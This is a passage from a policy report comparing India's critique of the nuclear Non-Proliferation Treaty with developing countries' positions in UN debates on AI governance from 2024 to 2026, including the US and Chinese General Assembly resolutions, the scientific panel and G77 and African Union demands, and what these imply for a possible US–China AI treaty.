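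India had turned down an American offer before then. A 1978 law allowed the United States to sell nuclear fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Jimmy Carter visited India that year and offered help with its nuclear programme, including a heavy-water plant, if India put the rest of its facilities under inspection. According to Nye, Indian officials associated the idea with signing the NPT, and so with discrimination, and would not treat it as a practical bargain. India might have gained a good deal of civilian technology in exchange for its weapons option.

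Trivedi's complaint about civilian technology is stronger when applied to countries that had accepted the treaty. Japan had ratified it by 1977 but still needed American permission to open its plant at Tokaimura for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and Carter at first opposed the plant. The United States also talked South Korea out of buying a French plant of the same kind, making clear that American protection depended on dropping the purchase. Article IV promises the parties the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, but a group of exporters that included few developing countries decided what was possible.

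In Carter's defence, his administration also gave up reprocessing at home. The industry wanted to open a partly finished plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, but officials reasoned that they could hardly persuade other countries to hold back if the United States went ahead. Leading states seldom accept the limits they recommend to others, but even this concession did not placate Japan, which asked for an exception.

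### The promise to disarm

The promise in Article VI had no deadline, and the nuclear powers did not hurry to keep it. Their arsenals grew for the treaty's first sixteen years, much as Trivedi had feared. By most estimates the world had roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The total later fell to roughly 12,000 because of deals between Washington and Moscow, the end of the Cold War, and cuts that each government made on its own. Pressure from the non-nuclear states probably contributed little.

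Those states had one real chance to apply pressure, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and its members had to decide how long to extend it. Nye predicted in 1987 that support for the treaty would be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. The superpowers had begun large cuts by the time the conference met in New York in 1995. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, on 11 May. South Africa, a year after its first free election, helped to broker the deal. Graham, who had led the American effort, and Shaw (1998) credited the result partly to a shared view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security.

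Singh called the extension unconditional and said it had legitimised the five arsenals for ever. He was right about the law, but the governments also adopted political promises alongside the extension. They called for a treaty by 1996 banning all nuclear tests, talks on ending the production of material for bombs, and a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty opened for signature on time but has never entered into force, and the talks on bomb material have never got going. The Middle East zone has not been created, and a dispute over a conference about it prevented agreement at the 2015 review.

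India is partly to blame for the test ban treaty not being in force. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including India, which has not signed. Singh objected that this clause put obligations on India without its consent, but the clause does not ban testing by a country that stays out, and it lets India block the treaty from taking effect. Singh's better point was that the established powers had agreed to stop testing after more than 2,000 explosions, when they needed tests least.

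Since 1995 the non-nuclear states have had review conferences, which work by consensus and at which they cannot threaten to let the treaty lapse. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May with no agreed document, the third failure in a row. The failure is poor evidence for India's charge. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on wording that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Chatham House also reports splits among the five nuclear powers.

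The changes to the disarmament section are more telling. The first draft contained the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession, which answers Singh's complaint almost exactly. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists this principle among the wording that later versions removed or weakened, along with criticism of new and larger arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the expired treaty that was the last to limit American and Russian warheads. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. American diplomats also tried to delete a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the test ban, but other states saved it.

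### Why most countries stay in

Replies to India start with the fact that 191 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons that they could not have built anyway, but several, including Brazil, Argentina, Sweden and South Africa, gave up programmes or a serious capacity to start one.

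Nye defended the bargain on practical grounds. He said a government might resent the superpowers' arsenals, but it worried day to day about whether the country next door was building a bomb, and the treaty gave it that neighbour's promise not to build one and inspectors to check. He accepted that the superpowers also had to make some progress on arms control. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times added the moral argument that a state that builds the bomb imposes risks on people in other countries who never agreed to them, so those people may object. It argued that non-proliferation is not hypocritical if it rests on an impartial estimate of the risks.

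Much depends on the word "impartial". The five recognised nuclear powers have judged their own arsenals acceptable and other countries' dangerous, and they hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which would enforce that judgment. But Harries's point about the 1960s still holds. A country can think the five hypocritical and be glad that its neighbours have no bomb, as Chile has reason to be about Argentina and Brazil.

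The argument is much weaker for India. In 1967 India feared China, which the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, so signing would have bound India without restraining China. But the treaty might have restrained Pakistan. Nye thought India's 1974 test had made a Pakistani bomb inevitable, because the pressure to keep up with India was so strong. India therefore had a sound security reason to stay out, but by testing it lost the treaty's most plausible benefit to it, restraint on Pakistan.

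The NPT's success depended partly on the kind of protection that Singh said India lacked. Nye explained that maintaining alliances was the best way to slow proliferation, and that South Korea and Taiwan held back from building nuclear weapons because they wanted American protection. The treaty kept its near-universal membership partly because some countries had a nuclear ally and others had no nuclear enemy. Singh was right that India had neither advantage.

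### A slogan for joining the club?

The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from the treaty's unfairness: that everyone should give up nuclear weapons, or that others should be free to have them. Trivedi had mostly drawn a version of the first. Singh still professed it, but in his essay, whose final heading is "Join the Club", he wrote that India was now a nuclear-weapon state, that this fact needed nobody's permission, and that the tests had corrected an imbalance.

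Some of the sharpest critics of this position came from South Asia and from the disarmament movement. A writer in Himal Southasian mocked the idea of fighting "nuclear apartheid" with an "anti-imperialist" bomb, and argued that better relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had made India safer just before the tests than it had been a decade earlier. India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition.

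In an interview with Jadaliyya about her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014), the political scientist and nuclear abolitionist Shampa Biswas says she thinks the nuclear order is unequal, and points out that a vast non-proliferation system has brought the world nowhere near abolition. But she also examines how India used the language of apartheid, which on this reading described a real hierarchy, to gain nuclear status for itself. Chacko, writing on India's postcolonial identity, takes India's talk of disarmament more seriously and sees a long-standing ambivalence in it. The two readings are compatible, since Indian officials could sincerely resent the nuclear club and still want to join it.

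India's later conduct supports Biswas. The United States imposed sanctions after the tests, and Singh then held two years of talks with Strobe Talbott, the US Deputy Secretary of State, who describes them in a Brookings book (2016). In 2005 George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by then 45 countries working by consensus, exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its facilities to inspection. India promised to continue its testing moratorium and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It kept the other eight, and its weapons, closed to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tighter conditions but gave way.

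The waiver largely ended the denial of civilian technology to India, which could now buy foreign uranium and reactors, but it did nothing for other countries. India could now trade on much the same terms as Egypt and Brazil, which had opened all their facilities to inspection and built no bomb, though it had refused to do either. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. The NPT had created two classes of state, and the waiver in effect added a third, containing only India. India has since sought to join the suppliers' group, but China has blocked it on the ground that India is outside the treaty.

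In 2017 the alternative that India had long said it wanted became available. On 7 July, 122 states, most of them developing countries, voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all parties equally. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal on a fixed timetable. The treaty entered into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state, including India, took part in the negotiations. India said the proper place for them was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the nuclear powers sit and any member can block a decision. That procedural preference was defensible, but a government that sincerely thought the division between haves and have-nots intolerable would have had reason to at least attend.

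### Which parts of the charge survive

India's conduct makes it a less credible critic, but several of its complaints are valid regardless. The countries best placed to make them are the non-nuclear states that kept their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2026 the six members of the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) said that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers after so many non-nuclear states had shown it. None of the six has nuclear weapons, so they cannot be accused of seeking recognition as nuclear powers.

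India's complaint about disarmament is the strongest part of the charge. The nuclear powers made a promise on disarmament, secured the treaty's indefinite extension partly because of it, and were still removing its specifics from drafts three decades later. The treaty's duties are also unequal, though most countries thought this worth accepting in return for their neighbours' restraint. The complaint about civilian technology applies mainly to the exporters, who added conditions that were not in the treaty, and India's own test gave them a good reason to start. The cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status was fair when the drafters chose it, but became unfair as the years passed without disarmament.

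India's objection could be met by applying one rule to every country or by giving India a better position. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group chose the second because it was much easier to grant. If India objected to a US–China AI treaty, Washington and Beijing might be tempted to make it a similar offer, and the other objectors would then lose their most powerful ally.

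## The UN General Assembly resolutions on AI of 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. Every member has one vote there, so both tried to win over as many developing countries as they could, whereas in 1967 American officials had concluded that the NPT could do without India. The Assembly adopted the American text, resolution 78/265, in March and the Chinese one, 78/311, in July. Both are recommendations and bind no government. They are useful mainly as evidence of what each power would offer to win other countries' support.

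### The American resolution, March 2024

American diplomats spent three months negotiating, including more than 40 hours in sessions with other governments, according to Data Center Knowledge (2024). A senior Biden administration official admitted to "lots of heated conversations" with Russia and China.

The United States tabled the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) on 11 March with 54 other sponsors. Ten of these were African, including Kenya, South Africa and Zambia, and Brazil, Argentina and Chile were also sponsors. China joined later, before the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March. By then there were 123 co-sponsors.

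The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which shows only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for one. That is still notable for a text that Washington had negotiated with Russia and Cuba. Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts*, goes further and takes the adoption to mean that all 193 members supported the resolution.

The resolution is mainly about "safe, secure and trustworthy" non-military AI. Its longest paragraph lists seventeen things for governments to promote, most of them safeguards, such as testing systems before release, labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and letting humans review automated decisions. The Assembly also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

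In a paragraph on developing countries, the Assembly called on members to help them gain "inclusive and equitable access" to the benefits of AI. It listed possible forms of help, including more funding for research, help in using "data and compute resources", affordable technology, and "urgently mobilizing" finance and technology transfer. The mention of compute is striking because the United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries.

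The resolution promises technology transfers only "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that lets a technology's owner refuse to share it. It sets no sums or deadlines and creates no body to check whether anyone has helped. It also puts no limit on the size or abilities of any model, so it has little in common with the kind of treaty that critics of a condominium fear.

### The Chinese resolution, July 2024

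The Assembly adopted China's resolution on 1 July, again without a vote and with American support. It had more than 140 sponsors. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary. He described the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping a country acquire skills, institutions and infrastructure. He said China had acted because the gap between North and South was widening, and that it wanted to stress the UN's central role in governing AI.

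The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) opens with the principle, absent from the American text, that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. Taken literally, this would rule out a treaty that let two countries train models forbidden to everyone else. But the sentence is in the preamble, and a supporter of a training cap could reply that a cap applying to every country gives them all the same opportunity.

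In the rest of the resolution, the Assembly mostly encouraged richer states to offer training courses, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. It also noted that open-source software and open models can help spread AI but carry risks, whereas the American text had only encouraged research on the subject.

In one respect the Chinese resolution was slightly weaker. In the American text, the Assembly "calls upon" states to assist developing countries, while in the Chinese one it "encourages" them to increase financing and technical help, a milder verb in UN drafting. The requests for help in the Chinese text are also addressed to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". That presumably includes China, which calls itself a developing country, but lets it decide how much help it can give.

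China may have cared most about the passage calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The American resolution had used nearly identical words, but in a paragraph addressed mainly to the private sector, to describe something governments and companies should work on together. China gave the words their own paragraph and addressed it to the international community. On the day of adoption, Fu criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

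China was therefore also pursuing its own dispute with Washington through a resolution about poor countries. The clause is still useful to those countries, since a government in Asia or Africa that loses access to American chips can cite it too. But it does not identify any practice as discriminatory, so an American official could say that export controls protect security and do not discriminate.

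China's resolution has much less on safety. It does not use the word "privacy", which recurs throughout the American resolution, and it mentions testing only in a list of the stages in an AI system's life. Like the American text, it leaves out military uses. According to Khaleej Times, an unnamed American official had said in March that the American resolution balanced development with protecting human rights. China's resolution keeps general references to human rights but drops most of the detail.

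| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, with 123 co-sponsors | China, with more than 140 sponsors |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI systems | Capacity-building in developing countries |
| Access to AI | Help with data, compute and affordable technology | "Equal opportunities", and wider access to infrastructure and skills |
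| Money | Calls for more funding and "urgently" mobilised finance | Encourages more financing, including through voluntary schemes |
| Safeguards | A long, specific list | General principles |
| Follow-up | None of its own | One report by the Secretary-General, "within existing resources" |

### What developing countries obtained

Neither resolution creates a fund. The only deliverable with a deadline was the Secretary-General's report on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity (last row of the table), and the Assembly provided no extra money for it.

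Developing countries' most valuable gain from the two resolutions may be a phrase in both preambles, which commits the Assembly to supporting their "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in international forums on governing AI. The United States drafted the first resolution, and China co-sponsored it. China then repeated the phrase in its own resolution, which the United States supported. A government that objected to a condominium could therefore cite wording that both countries had drafted and supported.

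Delegates in Geneva used the 1965 resolution on non-proliferation in much this way. But that resolution was about a treaty the Assembly expected, while the 2024 resolutions are about AI in general. Washington and Beijing could also argue that they had honoured the phrase by inviting other states to comment on a finished draft.

### The Global Digital Compact and the two UN bodies

On 22 September 2024, world leaders at the UN adopted the Pact for the Future. The Global Digital Compact, annexed to the pact, is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which governments decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on governing it. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to a recommendation by an advisory body that the Secretary-General had appointed.

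Member states took almost another year to settle how the scientific panel and the global dialogue would work. Spain and Costa Rica, rather than the United States or China, led the negotiations and drafting. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most two seats each, although their countries dominate AI. The panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

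The Dialogue is also modest, meeting for up to two days a year alongside other UN events, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

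Developing countries won places in both bodies and a list of topics that includes capacity in high-performance computing and open AI models, but no budget. The Secretary-General must support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and travel money for delegates from poorer countries depends on voluntary donations.

The G77 and China accepted this with some reluctance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but that nobody should mistake this for giving up its priorities, above all capacity-building and a real part in AI governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* also records that the United States, which did not ask for a vote on AI, demanded one that morning on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was alone in opposing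 it.

### Washington votes against the panel

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly considered the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated.

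America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to Newsday. The majority was lopsided, but 72 of the 193 members are not in the count, so the result does not show that the whole Global South voted for the panel.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* adds that she urged the organisation to return to its core missions and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Her objection exaggerated the power of the panel, which writes one non-prescriptive report a year. It makes more sense as a worry about the Dialogue, whose "common understandings" might become rules that Washington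 had not chosen.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's call for "the fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance." China's delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue." In less than two years, the United States had gone from collecting 123 co-sponsors for an AI resolution to opposing a UN panel that most of its allies supported. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains most of this shift.

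### What the rivalry was worth

The United States and China backed each other's 2024 resolutions, but they were also competing for the same supporters. The United States proposed a text on safety that contained a substantial paragraph on aid, and China answered within four months with one devoted almost entirely to development. Nobody has shown that either government wrote a particular clause to outdo the other, but each wanted well over a hundred sponsors and probably considered what those sponsors wanted.

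Competition is a limited source of influence. It produced promises without money, stopped when one of the competitors lost interest, and doesn't guarantee that developing countries will vote together. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the draft. Cuba defended developing countries' role in making the rules, and Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

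Zambia, an early sponsor of the American resolution in 2024, abstained. It complained that nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, and it was unwilling to vote for another text on AI governance while the problem remained. The problem follows directly from the Assembly's decision in 2025 to rely on existing budgets and donations.

If Washington and Beijing wrote a text together, they would have much less reason to court a country like Zambia. Both would be lobbying for the same draft, as Washington and Moscow did in the spring of 1968, and a government that disliked it could not turn to the other power for a better offer. They would not need a majority, since a treaty between two states can enter into force with two signatures. Zambia's vote would matter only if they wanted the Assembly's endorsement, or if so many countries refused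 to join that the treaty's limits stopped working.

The US–China rivalry brought developing countries no fund and no chips, so a supporter of a joint text could fairly answer that they would lose little. But the rivalry did lead each power to promise them a part in governing AI, and a treaty the two negotiated alone would be hard to reconcile with either promise.

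## What the G77 and the African Union ask for

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The United States took part at a lower level, through a White House science adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

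Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that six months of preparatory consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. A treaty limiting the most capable models would be a safety measure, so it would address a concern that governments as a group did not rank first.

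### What the G77 asked for

Between January and July 2026, the G77 and China made four statements about the Dialogue. The wording is cautious because each statement had to satisfy more than 130 governments, but the demands changed little.

The G77 and China want money to accompany any rules. Their *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from 13 January, asks for financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". On 8 April the group complained that the organisers' plan for Geneva left out the Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, and asked about the travel support that poorer delegations were hoping for. By July it was asking only for "innovative voluntary financing options", which rich countries can more easily accept or ignore, and it did not name the fund.

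On 8 May, the G77 and China called for technology transfer on "fair and equitable terms". The American resolution of 2024 had let owners refuse to transfer their technology, whereas the group's wording would let others judge an owner's terms, though the group did not suggest who would do so. The group also warned that measures restricting the flow of technology could widen the AI divide, but did not name any. American chip controls are the obvious candidate, but in April the group had also raised "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions, which matter most to members such as Cuba and Iran.

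The group also asks for "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. In May it asked for AI rules that "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". A low training cap would clearly be a constraint. But developing countries use the same language in trade negotiations, so the phrase is not evidence that anyone had a cap in mind.

In Geneva the G77 and China called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The group had been blunter in May, when it described any approach that sidelines multilateral processes, or excludes most of the world's people, as "neither sustainable nor acceptable". This is the closest any of the four statements comes to rejecting a condominium, but it was made five days before Donald Trump arrived in Beijing, so it was not a response to his talks there with Xi Jinping.

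The last demand concerns who writes the rules. The group said in Geneva that AI governance would fail if "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". Taken literally, that covers China as well as the United States. But in May the group had described the few countries and corporations that control data and computing power as "mainly from the North", which leaves out China, its most powerful partner.

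These demands do not amount to opposition to regulation. The group said in May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and that AI needed adequate safeguards. Its examples of risks were bias, surveillance and manipulation, not models escaping human control. Still, governments that want more than voluntary safeguards would find it awkward to reject a binding treaty on principle.

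### The panel's report

In Geneva the group said the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel, published on 1 July, confirmed "through scientific evidence" many concerns that developing countries had raised, above all about concentration.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. The other countries produced only 13 of that year's 107 notable models. Private firms produced 91% of these models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

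The panel also cites a UN Trade and Development estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The turnout in Geneva has probably lowered that number, at least as a measure of attendance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The panel defines the AI divide as a gap in both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can gain access but still lose control over standards and safeguards. The panel also mentions "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", meaning that whoever rents out computing power can threaten to cut it off. Either Washington or Beijing could make that threat without a treaty, but a joint threat would be harder to escape.

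The G77 cited the panel's report selectively, however. The panel also warned that AI's capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, that this could lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It judged the Global South "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse because countries there have fewer means of coping with the consequences. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A supporter of strict limits could therefore use the same report to argue to G77 governments that the countries least able to absorb an AI disaster have the most to gain from preventing one.

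The panel also sees both benefits and risks in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It says these models have a "sovereignty advantage", since sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the producer cannot see misuse or stop it. A treaty barring companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models would reduce that risk, but it would also eliminate the form of access that is hardest to take away.

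The panel does not take sides, since its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. It observes that developing AI is now so large an effort that it "may take coalitions of countries" or other major players to pool the money, computing power, energy and talent. This weakens the argument that a training cap would deprive poor countries of little, because thirty of them together might afford a run above the cap that one alone might never afford.

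### The African Union's plans

African governments have made plans to pool resources, though not yet for anything as ambitious as a frontier model. In July 2024 the African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which covers fifteen areas of action between 2025 and 2030. Governments were to spend the first two years on regulation, national strategies and fundraising, review their progress in 2027 and begin the core projects in 2028. The strategy includes a regional fund for responsible AI but does not specify its size.

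The G77 looks mainly to developed countries for money. The AU wants foreign help too, but thinks African AI should "primarily rely on" investment by African governments and companies, because this would give the continent capabilities of its own. It also says Africa plays a small part in global AI governance partly because most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, and African officials often do not hear about the events or lack the technical background to follow them.

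The AU recommended that its Commission lead Africa's participation in debates on AI governance and on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Washington and Beijing would probably cite those risks as the reason for a treaty between them. African governments had thus asked for a place in that discussion almost two years before the two powers agreed to hold one.

The largest sum is in a declaration that 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments on digital policy, signed at an AI summit in Kigali on 4 April 2025. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025) commits them to a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be drawn from public, private and philanthropic sources. They also promised "sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and support for an Africa AI Council.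 They did not settle how much any signatory would pay, or by when.

Nine months later the fund still existed largely on paper, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no funding formula or public timetable, and officials had missed dates for deciding who would sit on the council. Public debt across Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it, and some governments that had promised money for AI were cutting health and education spending. About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, which data centres need in large amounts.

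In April 2026 the AU's Peace and Security Council, which usually deals with armed conflict, held a ministerial meeting on AI. The Council's *Communiqué* (2026) asked the AU Commission to speed up an "African Fund for AI". It gave no sum and did not mention Kigali, so it is unclear whether this is the $60 billion fund. The ministers also told the Commission to hurry with a Common African Position on AI, which the continent still lacked less than three months before Geneva.

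The ministers' demands on technology went further than the G77's. They wanted African control of the "entire AI ecosystem" and industrial policies that support data localisation, technology transfer and the "disclosure of source code" so that Africa could catch up. The companies that own the code would resist disclosing it with or without a treaty. A US–China agreement to keep the methods behind the most capable models from spreading would also conflict with the ministers' demands.

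### How much money there is

African startups raised more than $200 million for AI over about two years, News Ghana reports. That is roughly 0.3% of the Kigali target, and investors decided which countries received it. In the first quarter of 2025, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of the continent's funding for AI startups.

Meanwhile, institutions keep announcing new schemes. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in Nairobi, through which they hope to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). In October a UNDP team travelled to Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026), so delivery had barely begun. In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed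 another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026).

The UN's own proposal is much smaller, with Secretary-General António Guterres asking for $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports his view that neither "a handful of countries" nor a few billionaires should decide the future of AI. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing countries' governments, traces the idea to the UN's advisory body on AI and to a report Guterres sent the General Assembly in July 2025. The fund would help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, compute, data and models.

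Guterres called $3 billion a small price. The fund would cover less than two days of capital investment by five American companies, which the scientific panel's figures put at about $650 billion a year in early 2026. It could pay for training, data sets and shared computing time in many countries, but not for an attempt to catch up with the leaders.

In July 2026 the fund was still a proposal. The panel wrote only that it "may help". The co-chairs of the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. They called for "sustained investment" but did not mention a fund. They also found agreement that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. That wording does not exclude two governments acting together, although the co-chairs also recommended the UN as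 a place to meet.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the fund could make the problem worse. If the big technology firms supplied the money, models and computing time, recipients would get more AI and become more dependent on those firms. The danger is real, but a ministry with no computing power is also dependent, and gets less benefit. Much would depend on whether the fund paid for things a country could keep, such as trained staff, local data and open-weight models, or for credits on an American cloud service.

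### Civil society names both countries

In the run-up to Geneva, two coalitions of campaigners issued a much less diplomatic joint statement. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). CIPESA (2026), an African digital-rights organisation in the alliance, published the full statement.

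The coalitions wrote that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems" and control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. They called the current course of AI neocolonial because communities in the South supply minerals, land, water and cheap labour but have no say in the result. In April, the G77 complained about data centres' use of energy and water and about mining for critical minerals, but it did not blame any country.

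The coalitions could speak frankly because none of their members needs China's agreement to publish a statement. Still, some campaigners treat the two countries differently. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean 2026), an article for the Third World Network, contrasts American deregulation with a Chinese vision of "shared benefits for humanity". It also cites an estimate that American language models drew about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. By that measure, the two countries were far from dominating the market jointly, at least in 2025.

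The campaigners mainly targeted companies, and in some areas they wanted more prohibition. They called for a global moratorium on selling or using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. A training cap would instead restrict systems by the compute used to train them, whatever they do. The campaigners also asked for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, to give researchers from developing countries access to public computing power. Exempting such a facility from a treaty's training cap would answer part of the lock-in charge, but the campaigners did not discuss caps.

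They also wanted countries to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. Under this principle from environmental law, all countries share a duty, but those that did most to cause the problem and are most able to fix it must do more. In an AI treaty, it would put the heaviest limits on the United States and China instead of letting them keep what they have.

### What can be inferred about a treaty

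None of the G77's four statements, the African documents or the civil society statement mentions a US–China agreement on AI or objects to a limit on frontier models. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) comes close to mentioning such an agreement when it says that governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone", but it does not name the economies.

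This silence does not show that developing countries would accept a condominium. Only the July statements came after China announced the bilateral dialogue on 19 May, and at that point neither power had proposed a limit to oppose. The G77, which speaks jointly with China, was also never likely to criticise talks that included China.

The safest inference is that the G77, the African Union and the South Centre would object to being left out. All three want a part in writing the rules, and the G77's May wording would apply to a text that two governments wrote alone and then offered for signature. Washington and Beijing could answer some of this objection by bringing a draft to the UN and letting others amend it, though perhaps not much of it if they had already fixed the main terms.

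An objection to the limits themselves is harder to infer. The South Centre asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" in AI regulation, which fits poorly with a single worldwide cap. But it wanted countries to have room to test rules suited to local conditions, and a cap far above anything trained in Africa or Latin America would leave them that room. The G77's complaint about barriers to technology would, however, apply directly to a treaty that depended on tracking chips and restricting their sale, even for countries that never meant to train a large model.

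Most of what these governments request does not require a frontier model. They want electricity, skills, data, affordable computing power and funding to pay for them. A treaty that only set limits would provide none of this, but many of them might prefer one that delivered some of it to the present arrangement, which has no limits and very little money.

African governments would also have to decide quickly. Until they finish their common position, most would probably have to respond to a US–China draft one at a time instead of bargaining as a bloc of 55.

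## India and access to American chips and models, 2025–2026

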